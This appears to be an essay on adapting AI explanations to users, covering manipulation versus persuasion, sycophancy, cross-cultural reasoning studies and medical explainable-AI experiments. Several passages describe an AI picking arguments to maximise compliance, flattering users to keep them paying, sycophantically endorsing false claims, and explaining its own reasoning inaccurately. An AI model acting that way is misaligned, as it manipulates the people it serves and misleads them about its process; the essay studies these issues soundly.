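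On the trickery account, the speaker's opinion of the reason matters. The philosopher Claudia Mills says manipulators pass off bad reasons as good ones. Jones does roughly this, since he doesn't believe Scripture supports his policies. But the family's wish to know is a good reason for this patient to have the biopsy, even though the AI based its recommendation on a guideline.

The political theorist Keith Dowding sets a stricter standard for persuasion in a democracy, under which people may not appeal to reasons they don't accept themselves. This would be a poor rule for medicine. Suppose a diabetic patient is fasting for Ramadan and her non-religious doctor wants her to eat. The most useful thing to tell her may be that Islam exempts the sick from fasting, even though the doctor doesn't share the belief behind this argument. It is also unclear what it would mean for an AI to accept a reason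 in Dowding's sense.

The hidden-influence account gives no clear answer. The patient can see and assess the argument about her family, which is how Susser and colleagues describe persuasion. But she can't see that the recommendation rests on a guideline, or that another patient would have heard a different argument. Loving one's family is not normally a weakness, though Susser and colleagues warn that personal hopes and desires can be used to influence people. The philosopher Radim Bělohrad holds that manipulators always misrepresent their intentions. On his view, an AI that pretended to have recommended the biopsy for the family's sake could count as manipulative.

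For Klenk, whether an AI is manipulating someone depends on how it chose its argument. An AI that tries several arguments and keeps whichever one leads the most patients to book a biopsy is manipulating them, even if that argument is sound. If it mentions the family because this helps the patient see why the biopsy matters to her, it is persuading her. Klenk doesn't require speakers to be selfless, so a marketer can list a medicine's actual benefits on a poster without manipulating readers, even if the marketer doesn't care about each reader's goals.

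In another case, Kelly has good reasons for wanting Bart to vote for Biden but knows that Bart won't take them in, so he appeals instead to Bart's fondness for donkeys, the symbol of the Democratic Party. Klenk can't decide whether this is manipulation, but it would fail the publicity test, since Bart would presumably feel foolish if Kelly explained what he had done.

The AI can also use this test. It could tell the patient that the guideline recommends a biopsy, and add that since her family matters so much to her, she may want to consider that they would like to know. She then learns where the recommendation came from, and the argument about her family is just as good as before. Jones could not admit his doubts about Scripture without losing the votes he won by quoting it. So an AI can reasonably argue from values that played no part in its decision, as long as it says what the decision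 was based on. Experiments such as the one Park and colleagues ran, with advisors that share a user's reasons, could test whether people would notice or mind the difference.

But openness does not make every influence acceptable. Klenk describes Zaire, an expert in online marketing who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly why she is seeing them, but they still make her doubt her decision not to plan for children. An AI's explanation of why it adapted an answer may also not match what it did, as happened when Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it had added two numbers. Asking the AI is therefore a weak way to run the publicity test, and developers need to check what the system does.

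### Manipulation by a system that intends nothing

Most of these accounts refer to the speaker's intentions, which makes them hard to apply when the speaker is a program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical algorithm that tests different versions of a website and keeps those that increase purchases. It might settle on tactics that we would call manipulative if a salesperson used them, although nobody chose them. One response is that manipulation requires no intention, and another is that the algorithm isn't manipulating anyone. Some philosophers say that it manipulates only in a looser sense. Others hold its designers responsible if they didn't take enough care to prevent such tactics.

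Klenk's view has an advantage here because researchers can test it without settling whether an AI has intentions. They could give a system a choice between an explanation that helps patients understand the biopsy and one that gets more of them to agree to it. If the system reliably picked the second, it would be behaving as Klenk's manipulator does. Klenk suggests using causal models of this sort to identify manipulation.

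### How sycophancy differs

Persuasion and manipulation both aim to influence the listener, whereas a sycophantic AI shifts its answer towards the listener's view. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) defines AI sycophancy as excessive or uncritical agreement with what a user asserts about facts, judgments or feelings. A human flatterer usually wants something, such as a promotion, but an AI can be sycophantic without any such aim, because its training favoured agreement over accuracy.

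Users may also welcome sycophancy. Du and colleagues cite studies in which people liked a computer's flattery, and judged the computer more favourably for it, even when they recognised the praise was insincere or inaccurate. This makes the publicity test a weak safeguard, since flattery might still work after an AI admitted to it.

Du and colleagues distinguish informational, cognitive and affective sycophancy. Informational sycophancy endorses a false claim, as when an AI agrees that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Cognitive sycophancy endorses a bad inference, as when an AI tells a student that a failed exam may well ruin their future. Affective sycophancy reinforces a feeling, as when an AI tells a user who is furious with a colleague that anyone would be just as angry. The affective category is broader than the definition in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, which requires that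 the answer become less accurate or complete. Both definitions may still cover the reply to the angry user, because the AI has heard only one side of the quarrel and has no basis for saying that anyone would feel the same.

Du and colleagues expect the harm from sycophancy to depend on how closely the praise in a message fits the user, and on how often the AI asks the user to explain or reconsider during the conversation. Suppose someone plans to put all their retirement savings into one cryptocurrency because it doubled in value last month. The researchers expect a reply that calls this a great idea to do more harm if it also cites the user's expertise in finance. They expect questions such as "Could there be another explanation?" to reduce the harm, even when the AI also agrees too readily. Both are hypotheses, and testing them takes experiments.

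Someone who checks each of an assistant's replies separately could also miss sycophancy that develops over many of them. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, give the hypothetical example of a person who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is kind and plausible, but over many sessions the assistant learns which explanations the person accepts and offers more of them, until other explanations become harder for the person to consider.

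Sycophancy and manipulation can overlap. If a company trained an assistant to flatter users so that they would keep paying for it, the flattery would be manipulation on Klenk's view. It would also be manipulation on Susser and colleagues' view if users couldn't easily find out. Flattery without that purpose would still be sycophancy.

### The case against refusing to adapt

Giving everyone the same technical explanation to avoid manipulation or sycophancy can itself be wrong. The philosopher Marcia Baron treats manipulativeness as a vice of excess, of trying too hard to influence people. She thinks the opposite vice is holding back advice that people need, as when a host lets a drunk guest drive home.

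Klenk's account supports a similar conclusion. For Klenk, an explanation reveals reasons only if it helps the listener recognise those reasons and act on them. He remarks that written proofs would always reveal reasons to Mr Spock, the logical character in *Star Trek*. Most patients are not like Spock, and stating Bayes' rule doesn't reveal reasons to a patient who can't read it. Refusing to adapt may even be manipulative. A hospital that writes its consent form in dense legal language because people sign it without asking questions wants their agreement and doesn't care whether they understand.

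This argument supports adapting the wording and form of an explanation, and often the reasons it cites, because different people can recognise different reasons. It does not support hiding the risk of bleeding or changing the 9% figure, since either would leave the patient understanding her reasons less well.

The main reply is that people may stop checking reasoning that looks like their own. Wang's *Transparency as Manipulation?* (2022) raises a related worry about openness. Its example is FICO's credit score, which over 90% of US lenders use. As Klenk reconstructs the argument, people who learn that paying bills on time raises their score come to see this rule as natural and stop asking whether the system is fair. Klenk answers that any unfairness lies in the system, not the explanation, and that there is no evidence that people would challenge the system more if FICO kept it secret.

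A similar answer applies to familiar reasoning. Du and colleagues suggest that people accept an AI's agreement more readily when it fits what they already believe, but also when they see the AI as an authority. A patient who is given Bayes' rule may therefore accept the result because it looks expert, and examine it no more closely than she would a friendly story. She needs an explanation she can check. The count of 1,000 people allows this and is also familiar. If the AI told her that her chance of illness was 90%, she could see that 9 ill people among 98 positive results is far lower than that.

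## Psychological studies of reasoning across cultures

Psychologists have found real differences in how cultural groups reason, but these are not much help to a developer who wants to predict how one user thinks. A patient in Seoul and a patient in Chicago may both want an explanation they can check, and the same explanation may not suit them both, but their countries and languages give an AI little basis for guessing what would suit each of them.

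### The theory of analytic and holistic thinking

*Culture and Systems of Thought* (Nisbett, Peng and colleagues, 2001) presents the best-known theory, which argues that Westerners tend to think analytically and East Asians holistically. Analytic thinking means attending to objects, their categories and the rules those categories follow, while holistic thinking means attending to context, relationships and change.

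Nisbett and colleagues begin their explanation with how people made a living. Farming in ancient China, especially rice farming, required neighbours to cooperate, so people had to pay attention to one another and avoid quarrels. The ancient Greeks relied more on herding, fishing and trade, and could argue in public at little risk. Nisbett and colleagues propose that people who watch their social surroundings closely also come to explain physical events by the context in which they happen. People with fewer social constraints can concentrate on the object they want to affect and look for rules about it. Public debate also gives people a reason to look for contradictions in an opponent's argument, while those who need to preserve harmony benefit more from compromise. They admit that this history is speculative, but experiments can test whether people today differ in the ways it predicts.

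Some experiments asked people to group things. In 1972, L.-H. Chiu asked children which two of three pictures went together. Given a man, a woman and a child, American children tended to pair the man and the woman because both are adults. Chinese children tended to pair the woman and the child because a mother takes care of her baby. Ara Norenzayan and others later tested whether people judge similarity by a rule or by overall resemblance. They showed participants an object and two groups of four similar objects, and asked which group the object was more similar to. One group looked broadly like the object. The other looked less like it, but every member shared one feature with it, such as a curved stem. Most European Americans chose the group with the shared feature, most East Asians chose the one with the overall resemblance, and Asian Americans split evenly.

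In other experiments, when people explained behaviour, Americans tended to cite a person's character, such as recklessness or kindness, whereas Hindu Indians more often cited roles, obligations and physical surroundings. In one experiment, Koreans and Americans read an essay whose writer had been told which side to argue. People often assume that such a writer believes the essay anyway. When participants first had to write an assigned essay themselves, Koreans became much less likely to assume this, but Americans did not. Americans and Chinese showed the same contrast when explaining ambiguous physical events, such as objects floating or moving near magnets, but gave almost identical explanations when the cause was obvious, as with levers or colliding balls.

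Attending to context doesn't always lead to better judgment. Koreans and Americans read about a kind young seminarian who was late to deliver a sermon and passed a man asking for help. Before learning what he did, both groups put the chance that he would help at about 80%. Among participants who learned that he had walked past, Americans said they would still have predicted about 80%, but Koreans said about 50%. The Koreans' lower figure shows hindsight bias, the feeling of having known the outcome all along. An AI that copied the typical American habit would read too much into the essay, and one that copied the typical Korean habit would be too quick to call an outcome foreseeable.

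### Contradictions and syllogisms

Kaiping Peng and Nisbett also gave Chinese and American students pairs of findings that seemed to conflict. In one pair, the first finding supported keeping older inmates in prison during overcrowding, because many had committed severely violent crimes, and the second supported releasing them first, because they were less likely to offend again. Americans who read both findings in a pair rated the more plausible one higher than did Americans who had read it alone. Chinese students who read both rated them equally plausible, and rated the weaker finding higher than did Chinese students who had read it alone. Nisbett and colleagues consider both reactions dubious, since contradicting a claim doesn't make it more likely to be true.

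In one study, Koreans and Americans were equally in favour of funding a scientific project after reading strong arguments for it. When the researchers added some weak arguments against it, Koreans became less favourable and Americans became more so. An AI that adds a weak objection for balance could therefore push two readers in opposite directions.

In a shopping experiment, Americans and East Asians chose among three products. Two were each best on one feature, and the third was in between on both. When they didn't have to give reasons, the two groups chose the middle product about equally often. When they had to justify their choice, Americans moved towards one of the extremes and cited a rule, such as that a computer's memory matters more than its disk space, while East Asians moved towards the middle product. An assistant that asks users to explain themselves might bring out a cultural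 style that would not otherwise have affected their decision.

Norenzayan and colleagues also tested formal logic. Korean and American university students judged whether conclusions followed from premises. The Koreans were more inclined than the Americans to reject a valid argument because its conclusion was implausible. When the arguments had no real-world content, the two groups did equally well. So the Korean students could follow the logic just as well, but relied more on what they already knew when it conflicted with the logic.

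The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria had seen a stronger form of this in the early 1930s, when he interviewed peasants in Central Asia. He told them that in the Far North, where there is snow, all bears are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the Far North. He asked what colour the bears there were. Many people who couldn't read declined to answer, saying that they had never been there or that he should ask someone who had. People with even a little schooling usually said "white".

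Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole later studied the Vai of Liberia, some of whom learn a local script outside school. Schooling improved people's answers to syllogisms, but knowing the script made little difference. In 2005 Maria Dias, Antonio Roazzi and Paul Harris reported that unschooled adults in Brazil reasoned better from unfamiliar premises when the problem was set on another planet. Luria's peasants may therefore have been able to draw the conclusion but unwilling to take a stranger's premises as given. A user who resists a hypothetical question may need a different question more than a different kind of logic, and their schooling may predict this better than their nationality.

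### A test in eleven countries

Most participants in this research were students, and most of the Westerners were Americans. Nisbett and colleagues suspected that Americans might differ from East Asians more than Europeans do. Čeněk (2025), in *Cross-cultural similarities and differences in perception of tasks of varying complexity*, lists many studies that support the theory but admits that the list is partly cherry-picked and that other studies found no difference or used more diverse samples.

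*Investigating the Geography of Thought Across Eleven Countries* (Lacko, Čeněk and colleagues, 2025) tested 993 university students in Armenia, Australia, Brazil, Bulgaria, Czechia, Germany, Ghana, the Philippines, Slovakia, Taiwan and Türkiye. The researchers preregistered their plan (recorded it in advance), so they had less room to pick whichever analysis gave the neatest result. Their three tasks used two kinds of picture. One kind shows a large figure made of small ones, such as a big letter built from little letters, and participants identify either the large or the small figure. Speed with the large figure counts as a sign of holistic thinking, and speed with the small ones as a sign of analytic thinking. The other kind hides a simple shape inside a complex one, and finding it quickly counts as a sign of analytic thinking.

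The countries differed, but those that psychologists usually call holistic or analytic did not consistently show the pattern the theory predicts. According to the University of the Philippines' *Multi-site study finds no clear proof that “Western” respondents favor analytic thinking* (2026), the Filipino students' results closely resembled those of the Slovak students. The researchers also looked for types of student who were strong in one style and weak in the other, and found none.

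This is good evidence against a simple East-West divide in how people perceive figures. It is weaker evidence against the rest of the theory, because testing whether people can find a hidden triangle reveals little about how they explain a crime or handle conflicting advice. The study also included only one East Asian country, Taiwan, and left out the United States, China, Japan and South Korea, where researchers had gathered most of the original evidence.

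Other tasks still show some of the expected differences. Čeněk's thesis covers eight studies, including some that tracked people's eyes as they viewed complex scenes. East Asian participants gave relatively more attention to the background than several Central European, Turkish and Ghanaian groups did. But the result depended on whether the researchers measured how long people looked or how often. The order of the countries from analytic to holistic also changed from task to task, so a developer's ranking of them would depend on the task used.

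### What people say about themselves

*The Dialectical Self Around the World* (Spencer-Rodgers, Major-Siciliano and colleagues, 2026) reported a result closer to the theory. It combined 139 questionnaire studies covering 23,629 participants in 28 countries. All the studies used the Dialectical Self Scale, which measures how far people see themselves as contradictory and changeable. Someone who loves their partner, is sometimes infuriated by them, and sees no problem in feeling both is thinking dialectically in this sense.

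*East Asian countries lead the world in embracing contradiction and change* (Setionago, 2026) reports that South Korea, Taiwan, Japan, China and Hong Kong scored highest. Several European and Latin American countries scored much lower. Many English-speaking Western countries were closer to the middle, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Culture plays key role in people comfortable with contradiction and change*. So the world does not divide neatly into East and West, even on this measure.

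The two studies don't contradict each other, because one timed people looking at figures and the other asked people to describe themselves. Taiwanese participants scored near the top on the questionnaire but did not show a clear holistic pattern on the figures. Someone can see herself as full of contradictions and still quickly find a triangle hidden among other lines. Lacko, Prošek and colleagues (2023), in *Analytic and holistic cognitive style as a set of independent manifests*, note that questionnaires about thinking style often show no relation to performance on tasks that supposedly measure the same style.

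Questionnaires may capture how people think they should reason as well as how they do. Where people consider it wise to accept contradiction, they may be more willing to say that they do so. Such answers could help an AI respect a user's standards, but they would be a poor basis for predicting which explanation the user will understand.

The questionnaire results also complicate the theory's explanation of the differences. Nisbett and colleagues traced holistic thinking to life in close-knit groups, but Spencer-Rodgers and colleagues found that countries' scores were unrelated to collectivism, the tendency to put the group before the individual. Scores were higher in countries with strong Buddhist traditions or a history of rice farming. The link with rice fits the 2001 theory, but neighbouring countries often share both a crop and a religion, so a comparison of 28 countries can't easily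 show which matters. Many countries contributed only one or a few studies, most participants were urban university students, and much of Africa and South Asia is barely represented.

### From groups to individuals

Even if two countries differ on average in how people reason, each person in them may not have a general reasoning style. *If you find a correlation at the cultural level* (Gonzalez, 2011) describes a 2010 study by Gonzalez, Jinkyung Na, Nisbett and others, which used 10 measures of analytic and holistic thinking and 10 of whether people see themselves as independent or as part of a web of relationships. The measures distinguished cultures and social classes in the expected way. But within those groups, the measures were barely correlated with each other, so a person who grouped objects holistically was hardly any more likely than others in the group to explain behaviour holistically.

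An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose that on each of ten tasks, 60% of people in country A and 40% of people in country B give the holistic answer, and that within each country, a person's answer on one task is unrelated to their answers on the others. People in A will average six holistic answers and people in B four, and the countries will differ on every task. But knowing that someone from A grouped objects holistically doesn't help predict how they will explain a crime, because the chance of a holistic explanation is still 60%. Even in A, only about 17% of people would fit the profile of a "typical" holistic thinker by giving the holistic answer on eight or more tasks.

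In this example, an AI given only a user's country would guess right 60% of the time on any one task, compared with 50% for a coin toss. That might justify trying one kind of explanation first if the AI had no other information, but not treating the user as a holistic thinker in general.

Unreliable measures probably don't explain why the correlations were close to zero, although they could make a real relationship look much weaker. Lacko and colleagues report that four of the thinking tasks in the 2010 study had correlations of only 0.47 to 0.70 between people's first and second attempts. The correlation between two measures can't normally exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For two tasks with reliabilities of 0.47 and 0.70, the limit is √(0.47 × 0.70), or about 0.57.

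*Culture and personality revisited* (Na, Grossmann and colleagues, 2020), a later study, also makes it unlikely that people's answers were just noise. The researchers tested 233 Americans and 433 Japanese from varied backgrounds and again found the usual differences between the groups, with negligible correlations among the measures. They then tested 485 Americans and Canadians twice, a month apart, and found that each person's pattern of results was fairly stable. People therefore do have habits of reasoning, but these don't form a single analytic or holistic style. Someone might regularly group objects by category, for example, but explain behaviour by circumstances.

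In *Cultural variations in global and local attention and eye-movement patterns*, Čeněk, Tsai and Šašinka (2020) gave Czech and Taiwanese students two tasks meant to reflect the same thinking style and found no significant relationship between the results. *Dimensions of Holistic Thinking* suggests that holistic thinking may be several separate tendencies.

People in the same country also differ a great deal. *A New Way to Look at the Data* cites findings that personality traits and values vary 9 to 15 times as much within countries as between them. If these figures refer to variance, a person's country accounts for only about 6% to 10% of the total. The share may be different for reasoning styles, but Julie Spencer-Rodgers, whose own study found clear regional differences, also says that many people in East Asia don't think dialectically and many people in the West do.

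Language is not a reliable guide either. Ji, Zhang and Nisbett (2004), in *Is It Culture or Is It Language?*, tested bilingual Chinese participants in either English or Chinese. In both languages, they grouped objects more by relationship and less by category than European Americans did. An AI that treated everyone who writes in English as an analytic thinker would misjudge many of them. Yet participants from mainland China and Taiwan grouped objects more by relationship when tested in Chinese, so switching language can change how the same kind of person answers. (Language models also answer differently in Chinese and English, which makes it harder to tell whether a change in a conversation comes from the user or from the system.)

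A person's reasoning style can shift within minutes. Nisbett and colleagues describe an experiment in which some people thought about what they had in common with family and friends, while others thought about how they differed from them. Those who thought about what they shared then found it harder to pick a simple shape out of a complex one. An AI would do better to learn from what a user has found helpful on similar questions than to infer a style from the user's nationality.

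### Culture in research on AI explanations

Developers often test explanations on users before release, which could reveal cultural differences directly, but Peters and Carman (2024) found in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* that most such tests could not have done so. They reviewed 206 studies published between 2012 and July 2022 in which people responded to explanations of an AI's decisions. They classed countries as WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) or non-WEIRD. About 12% of the world's population lives in WEIRD countries.

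| What Peters and Carman found | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| Showed no awareness that culture might limit the results | 193 of 206 (93.7%) |
| Did not report participants' country or region | 99 of 206 (48.1%) |
| Tested only people from WEIRD countries | 87 of the 107 that reported it (81.3%) |
| Tested only people from other countries | 9 of 107 (8.4%) |
| Tested both | 11 of 107 (10.3%) |
| Drew conclusions about people beyond those studied | 75 of 107 (70.1%) |

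Of the 75 studies with broad conclusions, 63 had tested only people from WEIRD countries. Studies that made broader claims did not have significantly more diverse participants than the rest. Peters and Carman counted a study's conclusions as broad if it contained even one unqualified sentence such as "users prefer X", so some of these researchers may not have meant to describe all of humanity. Peters and Carman accept that generalising is reasonable if culture doesn't affect the result, but they object that few researchers gave any reason to think it doesn't. They also checked 34 reviews of such studies, only one of which warned against overgeneralising.

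Peters and Carman suspect that culture makes a difference, because many AI explanations resemble the way Westerners explain behaviour. They call an explanation internalist if it cites an agent's inner states, and externalist if it cites roles, norms or context. For example, an internalist explanation of a bank robbery might cite the robber's desires and beliefs, while an externalist one might cite the economic hardship he faced. In their review, they counted an AI explanation as internalist if it claimed to describe the factors inside the model that produced the decision. Of the 206 studies, 88.8% focused on internalist explanations, and only 3.4% considered ones that cited things like social rules or context.

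Peters and Carman give the example of a learning program called Wiski, which tells students that it "thinks" an exercise matches their level. An externalist version would say that the exercise has suited most other users at that level. People from more collectivist cultures might find the second version more satisfying, though Peters and Carman say they know of no data on this. None of the studies they reviewed compared people's responses to the two kinds of explanation. Their argument depends on evidence about how people explain human behaviour, and people may expect a program to explain itself differently.

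The two versions also differ in what they claim, not only in wording. The second is a faithful explanation only if Wiski actually used other students' results. In another of their externalist examples, a program says it labelled a shape as it did because labelling such shapes is its task. That explanation mentions the program's role but does little to help the user check the label.

Peters and Carman warn that their own categories could encourage stereotypes, because people within a country vary and cultures cross national borders. *Beyond the 'east-west' dichotomy* supports this concern with a survey of 7,279 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 nations. The paper found that a simple contrast between independent and interdependent people could not capture how people around the world see themselves, and it used seven dimensions instead.

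Peters and Carman suggest that researchers study which explanations satisfy which people, and for which uses, instead of sorting users into two kinds of culture. They recommend recording details such as each participant's nationality, home language, country of residence and attitudes to the group, then checking which best predicts the participant's response. For Wiski, a developer could show both explanations to students from many backgrounds, and might find that a student's home language matters less than how hard the exercise is.

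## Experiments with experts and novices, clinicians and patients

The difficulty of an exercise depends partly on what the student already knows. An AI can find out what someone knows more easily than it can detect a cultural habit of thought, because it can ask a question that has a right answer. Medicine is a good place to test whether fitting an explanation to a person's knowledge helps, because researchers can compare people's diagnoses with the correct ones and see whether the explanation improved their decisions or only made them trust the AI more.

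### How expertise changes reasoning

In 1981 the psychologists Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser asked eight physics doctoral students and eight undergraduates to sort 24 textbook problems. The undergraduates grouped them by the objects described, such as blocks on slopes or springs. The doctoral students grouped them by the physical law needed to solve them. They might put a block on a slope with a weight on a spring, because conservation of energy solves both. The sample was small, and sorting problems is not the same as solving them, but researchers have found similar differences in other fields. So if an AI explains a problem by comparing it to another, a beginner may not see the similarity unless the AI also names the law.

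Doctors' reasoning changes with experience too. Medical students often reach a diagnosis by working back from the symptoms to what has gone wrong in the body. In 1990 Henk Schmidt, Geoffrey Norman and Henny Boshuizen argued that experienced doctors rely more on "illness scripts", which are stored patterns linking a disease to the people who tend to get it, the underlying fault and the usual signs. A doctor who hears about crushing chest pain in a 60-year-old smoker may think of a heart attack before thinking about arteries. Experienced doctors still know how the body works and can reason from that when a case fits no script. The same doctor may therefore want a one-line confirmation from an AI for a routine case and a causal explanation for an odd one.

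Eye movements provide some support for this. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which 16 people with different amounts of training examined 28 images of skin lesions. The experts were faster and more accurate, and their eyes stopped at fewer points, which suggests they were recognising patterns. If an AI reasoned this way and told a patient that a mole "looks like melanoma", the patient would have nothing to check.

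Patients have a different kind of knowledge. The psychiatrist and anthropologist Arthur Kleinman distinguished disease, the malfunction a doctor looks for, from illness, the patient's experience of being unwell. In the 1970s he proposed that doctors and patients each have an "explanatory model" of a sickness, which covers its cause, why it began when it did, its severity and what treatment should achieve. For example, a patient who thinks hypertension means being too tense may take her blood pressure tablets only on stressful days. Explaining how the drug relaxes blood vessels wouldn't address her reason for skipping them.

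Kleinman advised doctors to ask patients what they think caused the problem and what they fear most about it, then explain their own view and negotiate a treatment. An AI could do this without agreeing that tension is the cause. Kleinman drew largely on fieldwork and individual cases, which can show that patients have their own explanations of illness but not how often asking about them improves treatment.

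### Doctors and natural frequencies

Expertise in medicine doesn't guarantee expertise in probability. The count of 1,000 people used to explain the screening test is an example of what Gerd Gigerenzer calls natural frequencies. In 1998 Ulrich Hoffrage and Gigerenzer gave 48 German doctors, who had practised for 14 years on average, four diagnostic problems each, two stated as probabilities and two as natural frequencies. The doctors solved 10% of the problems stated as probabilities and 46% of those stated as frequencies. Because each doctor worked with both formats, a difference in ability between two groups can't explain the gap.

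Gigerenzer later gave the breast cancer problem to 160 gynaecologists, and only 21% solved it, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among the four answers offered. Nearly half chose 90%. After they learned to turn the probabilities into counts in a training session, 87% answered correctly. There was no untrained group for comparison, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the problem again, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a change.

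Natural frequencies help, but most people still get such problems wrong. When Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs combined the research in 2017, they found that people solved about 4% of problems stated as probabilities and 24% of those stated as frequencies.

These experiments measured correct answers. They support fitting the form of an explanation to the problem more than to the person, because a gynaecologist may know a lot about breast disease but be close to a beginner at combining probabilities.

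### What people know and what they like

Educational psychologists have studied two theories about matching lessons to learners, and the evidence for them is very different. One concerns what learners already know. Detailed explanations and worked examples often help novices but can hold back people who already understand the subject. *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) traces research on this expertise reversal effect to the mid-1990s.

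The usual explanation is that people can attend to only a few new things at once. According to *Rethinking pre-training*, novices need detailed instructions because they have no organised knowledge to fit new information into. Experts already have this knowledge, so detailed instructions make them process information they don't need. *Greater Cognitive Effort for Better Learning* describes experiments in which readers who knew little about a topic understood an elaborated text better, while knowledgeable readers understood a sparser one better. In another experiment, adding a long explanation to an equation didn't help advanced students, who could already read the equation.

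Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod combined this research in a 2025 meta-analysis of 60 studies, with 176 measured effects and almost 6,000 participants, according to Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*. Learners with little prior knowledge did better with more help, by about 0.5 standard deviations, and knowledgeable learners did better with less, by about 0.4. A difference of 0.5 means that the average novice who received more help scored higher than about 69% of novices who received less. These studies measured learning, so they are weaker evidence about someone who wants advice on a single decision without studying the subject.

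The other theory, the learning-styles hypothesis, holds that people learn better when teaching fits their preferred style, so a "visual" learner should get diagrams and a "verbal" learner should get text. *The Modality-Specific Learning Style Hypothesis* sets out how to test this fairly. Researchers have to identify each person's preferred style, assign people to matched or unmatched lessons, and give everyone the same test. The results support the hypothesis only if the best lesson for one group is not the best for the other.

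The last requirement is easy to overlook. Suppose that visual learners score 80 with diagrams and 70 with text, while verbal learners score 75 with diagrams and 65 with text. Both groups did better with diagrams, so the sensible policy would be to give everyone diagrams, whichever format they prefer. The hypothesis predicts that verbal learners will do better with text.

In 2008 Harold Pashler and colleagues found hardly any studies that met these requirements, and several of those that did contradicted the hypothesis. The University of Twente's *Why is it time to move beyond Learning Styles?* reports that Hattie and O'Leary more recently reviewed 17 meta-analyses covering over 100,000 students and found that tailoring lessons to learning styles had virtually no effect. Some other estimates are higher, but an average benefit from matching doesn't confirm the hypothesis unless different learners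 do best with different lessons.

People are also poor judges of which methods help them. Australian Catholic University's *Learning styles* gives the example of rereading, which feels easier than taking a practice test but often teaches less. An AI that asks users which explanation they prefer, or learns from their ratings, could therefore settle on explanations that are pleasant but not very useful. It would do better to check what users understand, for instance by asking the patient how many of the 98 people with a positive result are ill.

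Research on learning styles mostly concerns pictures, sounds and text, so it doesn't show that matching analytic or holistic thinking would fail. But anyone who claims that such matching works should have to pass the same test, by showing that the two groups benefit from different explanations. If explanations that cite context helped holistic and analytic thinkers equally, an AI would have no reason to sort its users by thinking style.

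Even matching what people know requires care, because job titles and seniority are only rough guides to it. *Twelve Tips for Recognizing and Addressing the Adverse Effects of Medical Education* recommends assessing how far each learner's reasoning has developed instead of relying on their year of study. An AI could make the same assessment of its users for each topic.

### Explanations that resemble a dermatologist's

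Developers often add explanations to medical AI without checking whether they help anyone. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* (Ebraheem, Toghranegar et al., 2026) reviewed 30 studies, none of which had tested the explanations on the people meant to use them. Research on skin cancer is more advanced and includes some of the clearest attempts to give doctors reasons like their own.

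In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), Chanda, Hauser and colleagues trained a system on 3,611 images in which 14 dermatologists had marked the features they use to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from a harmless mole. The system diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two of these features, and showed the doctor which ones it had found and where. The doctor could therefore see a real step in the system's decision, but not how it recognised each feature.

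The researchers measured how far the system's reasons overlapped with the dermatologists' own. They doubled the number of features that both had cited and divided it by the sum of the numbers each had cited. If a dermatologist cites three features and the system cites two, one of which is the same, the overlap is (2 × 1) / (3 + 2) = 0.4. The average overlap between the system and a dermatologist was 0.27, about as high as the 0.28 between two dermatologists. Experts often cite different features for the same lesion, so there is no single set of expert reasons for an AI to match.

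The 116 clinicians in the study diagnosed images alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, and then with its diagnosis and explanation. The researchers scored them by averaging the share of melanomas and the share of moles that they identified correctly. The AI's diagnosis raised this score from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding the explanation raised it only to 73.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanation did significantly increase the clinicians' trust in the system and their confidence in their own diagnoses. Trust rose more when the system's reasons overlapped more with the clinicians' own.

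The explanation also made clinicians slightly more likely to agree with the AI. When the AI was wrong, agreement rose from 63% without the explanation to 67.9% with it. That increase was not statistically significant either, so the study doesn't establish that familiar reasons made the doctors more likely to accept wrong advice. However, it shows that trust and confidence can rise without a measurable gain in accuracy.

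The 2024 study had a more encouraging result. Chanda and colleagues asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose the same 16 images twice, first with an AI's diagnosis and then with an explanation as well. Their score rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a statistically significant gain, but a second look at the images might have helped even without an explanation. Among the 25 dermatologists tested with a more precise eye tracker, the gain was similar but not significant.

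Eye tracking also showed that when dermatologists were given explanations, their eyes stopped at more points if they disagreed with the AI (about 23 on average) than if they agreed (about 17). Some of the difference may arise because doctors disagree with the AI more often about difficult images. But if disagreement itself makes doctors look harder, an AI that always reasoned as its users do and reached the same conclusions would remove one of their prompts to check.

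### Lay people and primary care doctors

The studies of dermatologists can't show how the same explanations affect people without medical training. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports one experiment with 623 lay people and another with 153 primary care doctors. The work appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026.

The lay people looked at 12 images and decided whether each showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI classified 10 of the 12 correctly. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the prediction, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by a language model. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of help added to participants' accuracy.

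| What lay people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations helped the most when the AI was right and hurt the most when it was wrong. They produced the best overall result because the AI was usually right, although the overall differences between the four kinds of help were not statistically significant. If the effects stayed the same at other levels of accuracy, a written explanation would do better than a bare prediction whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. By that measure, most current systems should give written explanations.

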